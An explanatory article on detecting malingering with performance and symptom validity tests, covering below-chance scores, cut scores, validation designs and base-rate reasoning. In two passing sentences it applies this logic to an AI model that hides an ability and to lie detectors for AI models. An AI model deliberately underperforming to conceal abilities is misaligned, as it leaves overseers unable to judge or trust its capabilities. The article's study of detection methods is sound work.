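The best-known PVT is the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM). The examinee looks at 50 line drawings of common objects, one after another. The psychologist then shows each drawing beside a new one and asks which one the examinee has seen before. This format is called forced choice, because "I don't know" is not an option. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, the examinee also learns after each choice whether it was correct. The psychologist repeats the procedure, and about 15 minutes later can test recognition again without first re-showing the drawings.

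Recognising the fifty drawings is much easier than recalling them unaided. Under the usual cut score, given in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, fewer than 45 correct on the second or the delayed trial counts as a failure. Even people with severe memory loss can often score 45 or more. McWhirter, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Performance validity test failure in clinical populations*, cite a study of 20 people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that badly damages memory, in which 18 passed the second trial. They also describe four people who had lost brain tissue essential for forming new memories. All four passed the Word Memory Test, a similar PVT that uses words.

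### Scores below chance

Suppose someone recognises k of the 50 drawings and guesses on the rest. His expected score is

k + (50 − k) ÷ 2 = 25 + k ÷ 2

Someone who recognises nothing should therefore score about 25, and any real memory raises the score. To average 45, a person has to recognise 40 drawings. The table compares five invented examinees.

| Examinee | Drawings recognised | How he answers | Expected score |
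|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient | 48 | Honestly | 49 |
| Patient with severe memory loss | 30 | Honestly | 40 |
| Careless examinee | 50 | At random | 25 |
| Cautious feigner | 50 | Wrongly on purpose 15 times | 35 |
| Extreme feigner | 50 | Wrongly on purpose 35 times | 15 |

Guessers score 25 on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5. About 3% of them get 18 or fewer right, and only about 1 in 300 gets 15 or fewer. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the extreme feigner's score. Poor memory can't explain it either, because someone who remembered nothing would still be expected to score 25. He must have recognised many of the right answers to avoid them. A score of 15 is as strong a sign of memory as a score of 35, since both are 10 away from the average for guessing. The calculation holds for any test taker that chooses between two options,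 including an AI model that hides an ability.

Sweet and colleagues regard a score significantly below chance as evidence of wilful avoidance. Denney describes two objections. The first is that people who are not feigning can also score this low. Some patients in published cases had severe impairment and no reason to feign, and a few people who recognise nothing will score this low by luck. Denney replies to the point about luck that psychologists hardly ever test anyone with no ability at all. The second objection is that the avoidance may not be wilful. A below-chance score shows that the person took in the information, but perhaps not that he knowingly hid it. Researchers first developed the method for conversion disorder, in which people have symptoms, such as blindness, that no neurological disease explains and that they are not thought to produce deliberately. Denney thinks the question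 of unconscious motives cannot be answered for now, but he finds the field largely agreed on what such scores mean when the examinee is in litigation.

### Why most failures rest on the cut score

A feigner who recognises every drawing has to choose wrongly 32 times out of 50 to score as low as 18. Few people score that low. In *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"*, Erdodi (2023) examined 470 patients in the United States and Canada, and none scored below chance on the TOMM's second trial or on another forced-choice test. All the patients who scored at chance level had failed at least two other PVTs.

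Below-chance scores are more common in criminal cases. Frederick and Denney estimated in 1998 that 25% of defendants who claimed amnesia scored below chance on forced-choice tests. In a 2007 study of 105 defendants by Ardolf, Denney and Houston, the figure was 22%. The rate also depends on the test. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests in 1,032 forensic examinees. The TOMM produced the fewest below-chance scores. On the other two tests, the parts that looked harder produced more of them than the parts that looked easy, perhaps because feigners think a task that looks harder calls for more mistakes.

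A psychologist who flagged only below-chance scores would miss the cautious feigner in the table, who gets 35 right. The usual cut score catches him because it is based on how genuine patients score rather than on chance. Erdodi found that more than 95% of patients who passed all the other PVTs made no errors on the forced-choice tests, so even one error was suspicious.

Martin, Schroeder and colleagues (2019) pooled 60 studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the Test of Memory Malingering*. The table also includes meta-analyses of five well-researched PVTs (Sollman and Berry, 2011) and of the Rey 15-Item Memory Test, an older test in which people try to reproduce 15 simple items (Reznek, 2005).

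| Test and cut score | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| TOMM, second or delayed trial, below 45 | 46–56% | 96–98% |
| TOMM, second or delayed trial, below 49 | 59–70% | 91–97% |
| TOMM, first trial, below 42 | 59–70% | at least 90% |
| Five well-researched PVTs | 69% | 90% |
| Rey 15-Item, standard cut score | 36% | 85% |

Genuine patients rarely fail the TOMM at the usual cut score, but about half of the people who underperform pass it. Martin and colleagues consider a cut score of 49 acceptable for people who show no sign of serious impairment.

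One reason for the misses may be that people recognize the test's purpose. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, 16 of 20 volunteers feigning poor memory failed the TOMM, but 8 of them later identified it as a test for malingering. Feigners may also fake a deficit in an ability the test doesn't measure. *A meta-analysis of malingering detection measures* (Wallace, Garcia-Willingham and colleagues, 2019) pooled 11 studies of students who feigned ADHD and found an effect size of 0.84 for PVTs. If the scores followed a normal curve, that would mean detecting only about a third of feigners at 90% specificity.

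### Indicators inside ordinary tests

Psychologists can also take a validity score from an ability test they are already giving. The most familiar of these embedded indicators is Reliable Digit Span. In the digit span task, people repeat strings of digits, first in the order they heard them and then backwards. The psychologist adds together the lengths of the longest strings the person manages in each direction. If the warehouse worker repeats four digits forwards and two backwards, he scores 6 and fails under the common cutoff of 7 or less.

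Embedded indicators take no extra time, and examinees can't easily tell them apart from the rest of the test. But Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023) report in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* that they are less accurate than stand-alone PVTs. Because the underlying task measures a real ability, real impairment also lowers the validity score. McWhirter and colleagues cite a study of 15 people whose strokes had at first impaired their language. Only one failed the TOMM's second trial, but 73% failed Reliable Digit Span. With a lower limit, fewer impaired patients fail, but the test also misses more feigning. Among people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline that falls short of dementia, 16% failed at a limit of 7 and 1% at a limit of 5.

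Sweet and colleagues recommend using several PVTs that cover different abilities and are spread throughout the examination. One person may feign a poor memory and another slow thinking, and someone who answers honestly in the morning may not do so in the afternoon. Several failures are more convincing than one, although each extra test gives a genuine patient another chance to fail. Critics have questioned how much another PVT adds when the tests are correlated. *Collinearity, tetrachoric correlation, and criterion group assignment of examinees* (2025) tested such a critique by Leonhard and supports using multiple PVTs because each added information.

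### Genuine patients who fail

The principle fails when the task is too hard for the patient. Martin and colleagues found that the TOMM's specificity in people with dementia was well below the acceptable level. Other PVTs have the same problem. McWhirter and colleagues report that 18 of 20 people with mild Alzheimer's disease failed part of the Word Memory Test, even with a more lenient cutoff than usual. However, all 40 dementia patients in Erdodi's study scored above chance, so a rule that flags only below-chance scores would not have flagged any of them.

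The Word Memory Test includes another check for such patients. Someone with dementia does much worse on the hard parts than on the easy parts, while a feigner often does badly on both. In a 2011 study by Green and colleagues, 71% of 42 people with dementia failed the test, but all who failed showed the dementia pattern. But Green developed the test, and the check would also miss a feigner who produced the same pattern.

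People with intellectual disability also often fail validity tests. On the Validity Indicator Profile, a forced-choice test based on reasoning and vocabulary instead of memory, 32 of 40 people with this disability had invalid results on the nonverbal part, although they had no lawsuit to win. Denney reports that most of these results looked inconsistent or random, and only one suggested deliberate wrong answers. Failures are less common on easier tests. Among parents trying to regain custody of their children, who had reason to do well, 2 of 14 with an IQ of 70 or below failed the Word Memory Test and none of 17 failed a shorter version of it.

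Researchers disagree about how common the problem is outside these groups. McWhirter and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of patients with no known reason to underperform and found failure rates above 25% for some diagnoses and tests. They argue that these rates cast doubt on ability tests in general, because a failed PVT is supposed to invalidate a patient's other scores. Roor and colleagues object that the review mixed stand-alone tests with weaker embedded ones and included patients with dementia and intellectual disability, for whom specialists already advise against the standard cut scores. Their analysis left out those two groups and covered only the five well-researched PVTs. It found that 16% of 6,484 patients across 47 studies failed.

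Some of the 16% were probably underperforming, so we can't use that figure as the failure rate for genuine patients. Only four of the studies excluded people with an external incentive. The rates also varied widely. In one study, 46 of 64 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder failed the Word Memory Test, and it seems unlikely that so many were feigning. Sweet and colleagues say research does not support blaming several failures on depression, anxiety, pain or fatigue, but they allow for adjusted limits in dementia and in patients who take antipsychotic drugs.

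### What PVTs and SVTs each miss

A PVT misses a claimant who does his best on every memory task but exaggerates his pain, while a symptom validity test (SVT) misses one who deliberately fails the memory tasks but describes plausible complaints. If the people who exaggerated their symptoms were usually the same ones who deliberately failed tasks, one kind of test could replace the other.

Two studies of people assessed for learning or attention problems suggest that performance validity tests often fail to detect feigned impairment. *Predictive value of performance validity testing and symptom validity testing*, by Harrison, Beal and Armstrong, used the records of 2,463 students. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation* covers adults assessed for ADHD.

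| | Students | Adults assessed for ADHD |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a PVT | 14.6% | 28.2% |
| Failed an SVT | 33.6% | 7.8% |
| Failed both | 6.6% | 2.8% |
| Expected to fail both if the two were unrelated | 4.9% | 2.2% |

In both groups, the overlap was only slightly larger than chance would produce. More than half of the students who failed a PVT passed every SVT.

The link is stronger in some other groups. A handout from the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN, 2025) reports on 382 psychiatric referrals who took the TOMM and the Personality Assessment Inventory. The inventory's best single over-reporting scale explained 14% of the variance in TOMM scores (a correlation of about 0.38), and three scales together explained 18% (about 0.43). *Examination of the relationship between symptom and performance validity measures* (2024) compared three kinds of referral using the same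 two tests. All three over-reporting scales predicted TOMM scores in psychiatric patients, but none did in people with suspected ADHD or learning disorders. In people with mild brain injuries, only the Cognitive Bias Scale, which is aimed at exaggerated cognitive complaints, predicted them. The Response Bias Scale of the MMPI should also track PVT results fairly closely, since its developers chose the items for that purpose.

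Even a correlation of 0.43 leaves more than 80% of the variance unexplained, so the psychologist needs both kinds of test for the warehouse worker, who complains of headaches and low mood as well as a poor memory.

### Does failure mean low effort?

The b Test results suggest that people who fail PVTs aren't putting in less work. The feigners spent an average of 981 seconds on the booklet, about as long as the patients (1,021) and about 50% longer than the healthy people who answered honestly (635). They may have slowed down on purpose to look impaired, but that takes some effort too. These results count against describing PVTs as measures of effort, as some papers still do, including *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025).

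Denney presents a model by the psychologist Richard Frederick that separates effort from the wish to do well. Someone who wants to do well but doesn't try is careless. Someone who wants to do badly may answer without looking at the questions or work hard to get them wrong. Low effort therefore explains some failures but not below-chance scores, which are the clearest failures. It also doesn't explain the failures of people with dementia, who may be trying as hard as they can.

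The best evidence for the effort view is Green and colleagues' 2001 finding that invalid responding explained about half the variance in cognitive test scores. Denney takes this to show how strongly effort affects performance. But the same link would appear if some patients had deliberately failed everything, and a truly poor memory could also lower scores on both the validity test and the ability tests. When the warehouse worker fails a PVT, the psychologist can doubt that his memory scores reflect his ability, but attributing the failure to poor effort is a guess.

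## How can a malingering test be validated when no one knows who is malingering?

If the warehouse worker fools every test and examiner, his file will list him as a genuine patient. Researchers can't put him in a sample of malingerers, so they can't count how often their tests miss people like him. They can study malingerers who were caught, but those may be the less skilled ones. Sensitivity and specificity are easy to calculate only when researchers already know who is distorting. Researchers who test lie detectors for AI models face the same difficulty.

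Clinical experience can't substitute for knowing who is malingering, because psychologists get little reliable feedback on their judgments. *Assessment of Malingering and Falsification* (Faust, Gaudet and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of Horton and Reynolds' *Detection of Malingering during Head Injury Litigation*, contrasts their work with a test on which a bell follows every right answer and a buzzer every wrong one. People learn such a task quickly. But a malingerer who is believed has no reason to correct the psychologist, and a psychologist who wrongly accuses a genuine patient is likely to disbelieve the patient's protests. Even a court's verdict may rest on the psychologist's own testimony, so it can't settle whether the judgment was right. Yet *Review of Statistical and Methodological Issues in the Forensic Prediction of Malingering* (Leonhard, 2023) cites a survey in which 74% of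 neuropsychologists believed they could often or always recognise malingering.

### Telling volunteers to fake

In a simulation design, researchers know who is faking because they told those participants to fake. In one study of the MMPI-3, researchers told 163 students to feign mental health symptoms as if they were claiming compensation. Another 657 students and 223 patients from community mental health services took the test under the standard instructions. All the over-reporting scales distinguished the feigning students from the patients, and the table shows the three most effective scales. The last column assumes that scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread.

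| MMPI-3 scale | Effect size, feigning students and patients | Feigners detected at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Fp | 1.29 | 50% |
| RBS | 1.11 | 43% |
| F | 1.05 | 41% |

The comparison with patients matters more than the one with honest students, because a psychologist rarely has to distinguish a claimant who reports severe symptoms from a healthy person who reports none. The claimant has already said he is ill, and the psychologist needs to know whether he describes his illness the way genuine patients do. Suppose researchers try out two scales, each with a standard deviation of 10 in every group.

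| Invented scale | Honest students | Honest patients | Feigning students | Effect size against students | Effect size against patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 50 | 75 | 80 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Rare symptoms | 50 | 55 | 75 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

If the researchers had tested only students, they would have preferred the depression scale, which hardly distinguishes feigners from patients. In their AACN consensus statement, Sweet and colleagues therefore question the usefulness of comparisons among healthy people, except early in a test's development. Some newer MMPI-3 research still relies on them. In another simulation, researchers assigned 310 students to a control group or to feign post-traumatic stress disorder, a mild brain injury, or both. The effect sizes ranged from 1.12 to 2.47, but the study included no patients, so these figures may be a poor guide to how the scales would work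 in a clinic.

Some of the patients may also be exaggerating, so Sweet and colleagues recommend using patients who have nothing to gain from appearing ill, or testing whether their answers are valid. If some of the 223 patients did exaggerate, the scales distinguish feigned from genuine illness better than the table suggests.

Simulation studies can't show how people fake when their income depends on it. Volunteers fake for an hour and lose little if they do it badly, while a claimant may have months to prepare. The results also depend on how much the volunteers know about mental disorders. In one MMPI study, researchers compared undergraduates who had no training in mental disorders with people who had advanced training or had experienced the disorder they were exaggerating. The better-informed group produced symptom scores closer to those of real patients, and the validity scales were less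 likely to detect them.

Researchers can't easily predict whether volunteers will be easier or harder to detect than real malingerers. In the prison study by Edens and colleagues, the first edition of the SIRS detected far more of the inmates told to fake than of those staff suspected of faking. Liu and colleagues found the reverse with their Chinese translation. They report a sensitivity of 85% for suspected malingerers and 20% for feigning students, although their counts give 60% for the students.

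### Sorting real examinees with other tests

In a known-groups design, researchers use other evidence to sort real examinees, many of whom have something to gain, into feigning and genuine groups. They then see whether the new test distinguishes the groups. One such study of the MMPI-3 covered 550 people with disability claims, nearly all for workers' compensation. None of the claims concerned a head injury, and the main diagnoses were depression, adjustment disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder.

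The researchers sorted these claimants in two ways. They first compared those who had passed performance validity tests (PVTs) with those who had failed, and the Response Bias Scale (RBS) consistently showed the largest difference. They then applied published criteria for malingering, which combine test failures with other evidence. RBS again came first, followed by Fs, F and FBS. Fp, the best scale in the student study, was not among these four.

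The two studies may favour different scales because the students were feigning mental illness, while injured workers have more reason to exaggerate pain or memory problems. But Gervais and colleagues chose the RBS items because they were linked to failed PVTs, so the scale should do well when researchers use PVTs to form the groups. Two of the researchers also had a stake in the outcome, since one co-wrote the MMPI-3 and earns royalties from it, and the other led the development of the RBS.

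### When two tests make the same mistakes

Known-groups studies are partly circular because they judge one validity test by others. This can make a new test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the tests make the same mistakes.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 claimants are feigning. Researchers sort all 1,000 with an established test that catches 70% of feigners and wrongly fails 10% of genuine claimants. They then try a new test whose true sensitivity is 60% and true specificity is 90%. The table shows which claimants the new test flags if the two tests' errors are independent, and if they overlap as much as possible.

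| Claimants | Number | Flagged by new test, independent errors | Flagged by new test, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feigning, failed the old test | 210 | 126 | 180 |
| Feigning, passed the old test | 90 | 54 | 0 |
| Genuine, failed the old test | 70 | 7 | 70 |
| Genuine, passed the old test | 630 | 63 | 0 |
| **Apparent sensitivity** | | 47.5% | 89% |
| **Apparent specificity** | | 84% | 100% |

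The researchers don't know who is feigning, so they treat all 280 people who failed the old test as feigners and the other 720 as genuine. The new test looks worse than it is if its errors are independent of the old test's, but nearly perfect if the two tests share errors, even though it then misses 120 feigners and wrongly fails 70 genuine claimants. A perfect new test would appear to have a sensitivity of only 75% and a specificity of 87.5%, because the researchers would count the old test's errors against it.

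Tests that resemble each other are likely to share errors. Someone with a severe memory disorder may fail several PVTs that all rely on memory, and someone who exaggerates only his pain may pass them all. Leonhard reports an average correlation of 0.92 between validity tests and concludes that they are largely redundant, though he warns against relying heavily on any single number in his review.

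But a high correlation does not prove that tests make the same errors, because two perfect tests would agree about everyone without making any errors. Jewsbury, in a commentary on the review, objected that a correlation across all examinees can't show whether the tests still overlap within the feigning group and within the genuine group. Leonhard maintains that they do. To check each group directly, researchers would need to know who was feigning.

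Faust and colleagues accept that some circularity is unavoidable, because researchers need measures to learn what malingering is and need to know what it is to improve the measures. Researchers can still reduce the circularity by using evidence from outside the tests.

Sweet and colleagues describe one way to validate a new test using medical knowledge. Researchers compare people in litigation over a mild brain injury who have failed several PVTs with people who have moderate or severe brain injuries and are not in litigation. A mild injury such as the warehouse worker's should not cause lasting impairment, so if the first group does worse on the new test, brain damage is an unlikely explanation. The design also allows a check among people who perform credibly. Their scores on ordinary memory tests should fall as injuries become more severe, but their scores on a good validity test should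 fall much less or not at all.

### Leaving out the hard cases

Researchers often can't tell which group an examinee belongs in. A common example is someone who fails only one of several PVTs. Sweet and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of credible patients with no motive to feign had a single failure. In another study, a single failure probably reflected invalid performance in 57% of patients who had a motive. Some researchers classify such people as indeterminate and exclude them from the analysis.

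Excluding people who are hard to classify makes a test look more accurate. For example, if a study has 200 feigners and 200 genuine patients, and half of each group are easy to classify, excluding the rest means the test is scored only on the 200 easy cases.

| | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feigners who fail the new test | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Genuine patients who pass it | 98 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 180 of 200 |

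If the researchers report only the clear cases, the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, so a feigner is 40 times as likely to fail it as a genuine patient. If they include everyone, sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity to 90%, and a feigner is only 6 times as likely to fail.

The more hard cases a study leaves out, the better the test seems to work. Faust and colleagues call this the extreme group problem. Some studies exclude nearly half of their participants, or even more, so a weaker test can outrank a better one because its developers dropped more people. The published figures also come from the easier cases, where psychologists least need help.

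Leonhard examined 60 validation studies of the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM) from roughly its first two decades and rated them all at high risk of bias on a standard checklist for diagnostic studies. The TOMM's published accuracy may therefore be too high, though this doesn't mean that the test fails to work.

If researchers keep the ambiguous cases, however, they have to guess how to label them. As a compromise, Sweet and colleagues suggest setting the cut score using people who failed no PVTs and people who failed at least two, then applying it to those who failed exactly one and reporting how the test classifies them. In the study of disability claimants, the scales predicted probable or definite malingering better than they predicted possible malingering.

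The genuine group can also be screened too strictly. If researchers exclude everyone who fails a PVT, they may exclude patients who failed because of real impairment. The new test's specificity then appears higher than it will be when psychologists use the test with such patients.

### Comparing litigants with other patients

In a differential-prevalence design, researchers compare a group that probably contains many feigners, such as people in litigation, with one that probably contains few. They don't label any individual as a feigner. Sweet and colleagues report that several studies have found that litigation makes invalid symptom reports more likely. A useful test should therefore flag a larger share of litigants than of other patients.

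Leonhard gives 40% and 10% as commonly assumed rates of malingering in forensic and clinical settings. If those rates are right, a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% will produce these failure rates:

litigants: 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 10% = 30%

other patients: 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 10% = 15%

Twice as many litigants fail, which suggests the test detects something more common in litigation. But the comparison can't show which litigants are feigning, and in this example one in five of those who fail is genuine.

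The groups may also differ in ways other than feigning. Leonhard argues that a high-stakes examination can lower scores because people worry about the impression they are making while they try to concentrate. He cites a study in which 45% to 75% of patients with various brain injuries failed PVTs when distracted. If ordinary litigants are more anxious or distracted than other patients, more of them could fail a test even if none were feigning.

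### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers can also use the two equations to solve for the test's sensitivity and specificity. If they know the rate of malingering in each group and observe that 30% and 15% fail, they can do this without classifying anyone. This method is called mixed group validation, and it is one of several that Faust and colleagues suggest for studies in which group membership is uncertain.

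The estimated sensitivity depends heavily on the assumed rates of feigning. If 30% of the litigants were feigning, 25% of all litigants would fail the test. A researcher who assumed a rate of 40% would calculate a sensitivity of 45% instead of the true 60%. If 50% were feigning, the same assumption would give an estimate of 75%. Errors this large are plausible, since Horton and Reynolds say that at least 25% of litigated head injury cases involve malingering, and Leonhard considers the true rate unknown. The method also assumes that the test works equally well in both groups, which would be wrong if the stress of litigation makes people who aren't feigning fail.

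Researchers who use three tests don't need to know the rate of malingering in advance. Three pass-or-fail results can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies. A method called latent class analysis can use these to estimate seven unknowns, which are the share of feigners and each test's sensitivity and specificity. In this simple form, the method requires the tests to err independently among feigners and among non-feigners. If all three tests wrongly fail the same patients with memory disorders, the analysis will tend to count those patients as feigners and make the tests look more accurate than they are.

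Faust and colleagues also recommend taxometric analysis, which examines whether feigners form a distinct group in the first place. Suppose that feigners score higher than genuine patients on three scales, and that the scales are unrelated within each group. Researchers sort everyone by the first scale and look at how the other two vary together at each level. Their covariance is then

p × (1 − p) × D₁ × D₂

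where p is the share of feigners at that level, and D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the two groups' averages on the other two scales. At low scores on the first scale nearly everyone is genuine, at high scores nearly everyone is feigning, and in both places the covariance is close to zero. It peaks where each group makes up half. A clear peak therefore suggests two distinct groups and also indicates where to put the cut score. If exaggeration is a matter of degree, there should be no such peak.

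Studies of this kind have had conflicting results. Strong and colleagues found evidence of a distinct group in 2000 and 2006, but Walters and colleagues did not in 2008 and 2009. If exaggeration is a matter of degree, a test's sensitivity depends on how much exaggeration researchers decide is enough to count. Even a clear peak would not prove that the higher-scoring group was feigning, since very ill patients might also form a distinct group.

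### Combining simulation and known groups

A test is more convincing if it works in both main designs, because the designs have different weaknesses. A scale that detected only students' clumsy ideas about mental illness should do poorly with real claimants, and one that merely repeated the errors of other validity tests should do poorly with healthy volunteers told to fake. The RBS has worked in both designs. Its success with disability claimants is partly circular, but it also distinguished feigning students from patients in a study that didn't use a PVT to decide who counted as a feigner. Fp did best with the students, but the evidence for it is weaker for claimants like the warehouse worker.

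Few researchers have used both designs on the same population. *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* describes one study that did, using several tests, including the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS). The SIMS distinguished malingering defendants from controls, but it had poor specificity, and the researchers advise against relying on it alone. In an earlier study, it had failed to detect malingering in defendants. The researchers think the results differed because the two studies classified people by different criteria, so even a known-groups result with real defendants can depend on how the groups are formed.

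Neither design measures how well a test detects skilled malingerers. Simulation studies test volunteers instead, and researchers in a known-groups study may well classify a skilled malingerer as genuine. If he then passes the new test, they count his result as correct, which raises the test's apparent specificity.

People who are both injured and exaggerating are also hard to study, because simulators are usually healthy and known-groups studies usually sort examinees into only two categories. Faust and colleagues point out that a psychologist who calls such a person simply a malingerer is right about the exaggeration but misses the injury. These cases may be common. When a psychologist informally polled roughly 20 lawyers, almost all chose "injured and exaggerating" as the most typical presentation in head injury cases. If the warehouse worker has real headaches but reports them as twice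 as frequent as they are, we can't tell much from published accuracy figures about how likely the tests are to detect his exaggeration, and we can't tell from them how much of his pain is real.

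## What does a failed validity test say about one person?

Suppose the warehouse worker fails a validity test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, roughly the accuracy of the five well-researched PVTs. A specificity of 90% means that nine in ten genuine people pass, not that he is 90% likely to be distorting his results. To judge how likely that is, the psychologist needs the test's positive predictive value, which is the share of people failing the test who are distorting. This share depends on the base rate as well as on the test.

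Bayes' rule gives the answer. Imagine that 1,000 people take the test in a setting where 10% of people distort.

1. Of the 1,000, 100 are distorting and 900 are genuine.
2. The test catches 70% of the 100, so 70 distorting people fail.
3. It also wrongly fails 10% of the 900, so 90 genuine people fail.
4. In all, 160 people fail, and 70 of them are distorting, which is 44%.

More than half of the failures come from genuine people, because there are so many more of them. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

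| Base rate | Distorting people who fail, per 1,000 tested | Genuine people who fail, per 1,000 tested | Positive predictive value | Setting it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 70 | 75% | Injury and disability claims |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% | Ordinary clinics |
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 12.5% | Conditions that people seldom exaggerate, such as vascular dementia |

The settings in the last column come from surveys of experts. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* (Darzi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which 131 neuropsychologists estimated that 30% of people with injury or disability claims exaggerate. Their estimates ranged from 41% for mild head injury to 2% for vascular dementia. For ordinary clinics, Roor and colleagues cite an older survey that put invalid results at 8% and a newer one at 15%. The bottom row makes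 the test look more accurate than it is, because people with dementia fail many PVTs far more than 10% of the time.

People who pass are also more likely to be distorting in settings where distortion is common. At a base rate of 30%, one in eight people who pass is distorting, compared with fewer than one in 100 at a base rate of 2%.

A shortcut is to use the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the share of genuine people who fail. Here it is 0.70 ÷ 0.10 = 7, so a failure multiplies the odds of distortion by seven. At a base rate of 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 7:9, which is a probability of 44%.

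The likelihood ratio also shows why developers protect specificity. Sweet and colleagues compare two meta-analyses of PVTs. One found an average sensitivity of 56% and specificity of 95%, for a ratio of about 11. The other found averages of 69% and 90%, for a ratio of about 7. At a base rate of 40%, a failure would mean distortion in 88% of cases with the first pair of figures and 82% with the second, although tests with the first pair would miss more of the people who distort.

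### When a person fails two tests

If someone fails two tests that err independently, the psychologist can multiply the odds of distortion by seven twice. At a base rate of 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 49:9, a probability of about 84%. The tests err independently if genuine people who fail one are no more likely than other genuine people to fail the other, and the same holds among distorters.

Real tests often share causes of error. Suppose that one genuine patient in ten has a severe memory disorder and fails each of two memory-based PVTs 55% of the time, while other genuine patients fail each of them 5% of the time. Overall, 10% of genuine patients still fail each test. But 3.25% fail both, instead of the 1% we would expect if the errors were independent, so failing both is much weaker evidence of invalid performance.

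| Base rate | One failure | Two failures, independent errors | Two failures, shared cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 95% | 87% |
| 10% | 44% | 84% | 63% |
| 2% | 12.5% | 50% | 24% |

In this example, more than nine in ten of the genuine patients who fail both tests have the memory disorder. Two failures are therefore much stronger evidence against someone who clearly doesn't have such a disorder. Sweet and colleagues urge researchers to describe the genuine patients who fail their tests, so that psychologists can check whether an examinee resembles those patients.

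Overlap among distorters has the opposite effect. If people who fake a poor memory on one test usually fake it on the other, more distorters fail both, which makes two failures more convincing. But if results overlapped completely in both groups, two failures would mean no more than one, because the second test would always give the same result as the first.

Psychologists can make it less likely that two tests wrongly fail the same person by choosing tests that measure different abilities. Sweet and colleagues describe a study by Loring and colleagues of people with early Alzheimer's disease. A strict cut score on Reliable Digit Span wrongly failed 13% of them, and a cut score for recognising words from a list wrongly failed 70%. Only 5% failed both, fewer than the 9% expected if the errors were independent.

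Researchers disagree about how much PVTs overlap in general. *Collinearity, tetrachoric correlation, and criterion group assignment* corrects errors in earlier calculations and reports an average tetrachoric correlation of 0.57 between PVTs in 313 civil forensic cases, lower than previously reported. A tetrachoric correlation uses pass-or-fail results to estimate how closely the underlying scores are related. Part of the correlation comes from distorters failing both tests, as they should. If 40% of examinees were distorting, two tests with a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 90% and independent errors would still correlate at about 0.58. The reported average could therefore mean that the tests share few errors. But if the tests had a sensitivity of only 50%, independent errors would produce a correlation of about 0.34, and 0.57 would suggest considerable overlap.

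A psychologist can avoid guessing how much indicators overlap by combining them into one score and measuring that score's accuracy directly. Erdodi (2022), in *Multivariate Models of Performance Validity*, did this with five embedded indicators in 452 adults, using a score that reflected how badly people failed as well as how often. Judged against stand-alone PVTs, the combined score had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 97%. At a base rate of 10%, about 71% of failures would reflect distortion. Erdodi treats "indeterminate" as a legitimate third result for people who scored between pass and fail.

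### When a genuine patient takes many tests

Suppose genuine patients take five validity tests, and 90% of them pass each one. If the tests' errors are independent, 59% (0.9⁵) will pass all five and 41% will fail at least one.

| Number of tests | Genuine patients who fail at least one | Genuine patients who fail at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 7 | 52% | 15% |
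| 9 | 61% | 23% |

When tests share a cause of error, the failures fall on fewer people. If one genuine patient in ten had the memory disorder from the earlier example and all five tests relied on memory, only 30% of genuine patients would fail at least one test, but 11% would fail two or more.

Single failures are common in real patients. Sweet and colleagues cite the study in which about 40% of credible patients failed one test, and another by Davis and Millis in which credible people who took nine PVTs could be expected to fail one. That is close to the average of 0.9 failures that a 10% error rate on each test implies.

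Genuine patients seem to fail several tests less often than the table suggests. Sweet and colleagues report that computer simulations predict more false alarms than real patients produce, probably because genuine patients' scores bunch together instead of following a normal curve. Some tests also have a specificity well above 90%. If 95% of genuine patients passed each of the nine tests, only 7% would fail two or more. Based on the patient data, Sweet and colleagues support treating two failures as a sign of invalid results when a person takes as many as seven to nine tests.

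They also write that no one in credible groups fails more than one test, except people with severe disabilities such as dementia. This is partly true by definition, because many researchers classify anyone who fails two or more tests as invalid and so exclude them from the credible group.

Psychologists have no agreed rule for how many failures should count as the limit in larger batteries. Sherman and colleagues proposed in 2020 that they keep the ratio of failures to tests roughly constant, for example two failures out of seven or four out of 14. But a constant ratio doesn't keep the error rate constant. If errors are independent and each test has a specificity of 90%, 15% of genuine people would reach the limit with seven tests and only 4% with 14. Sweet and colleagues call the proposal premature. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation*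 leaves the right number of failures for large batteries to future research.

### Where base rates come from

All these calculations need a base rate of exaggeration, but people who exaggerate without being detected are never counted. The surveys of neuropsychologists record only opinions about that rate, so researchers have also tried to measure it in examinees.

Darzi and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of independent medical evaluations in North America, which an insurer, employer or other third party requests from a clinician who doesn't treat the patient. The studies covered 9,794 people, mostly with brain injuries or chronic pain, and all had some external incentive. The pooled rate of symptom exaggeration was 35%, but rates in individual studies ranged from 17% to 67%. Greve was first author of 15 of the 44 studies, so the pooled rate depends heavily on one group's examinees.

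Most of the studies decided who was exaggerating by using published criteria that combine an incentive with failed validity tests and other evidence. Darzi and colleagues found no study showing that these criteria are reliable or valid, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

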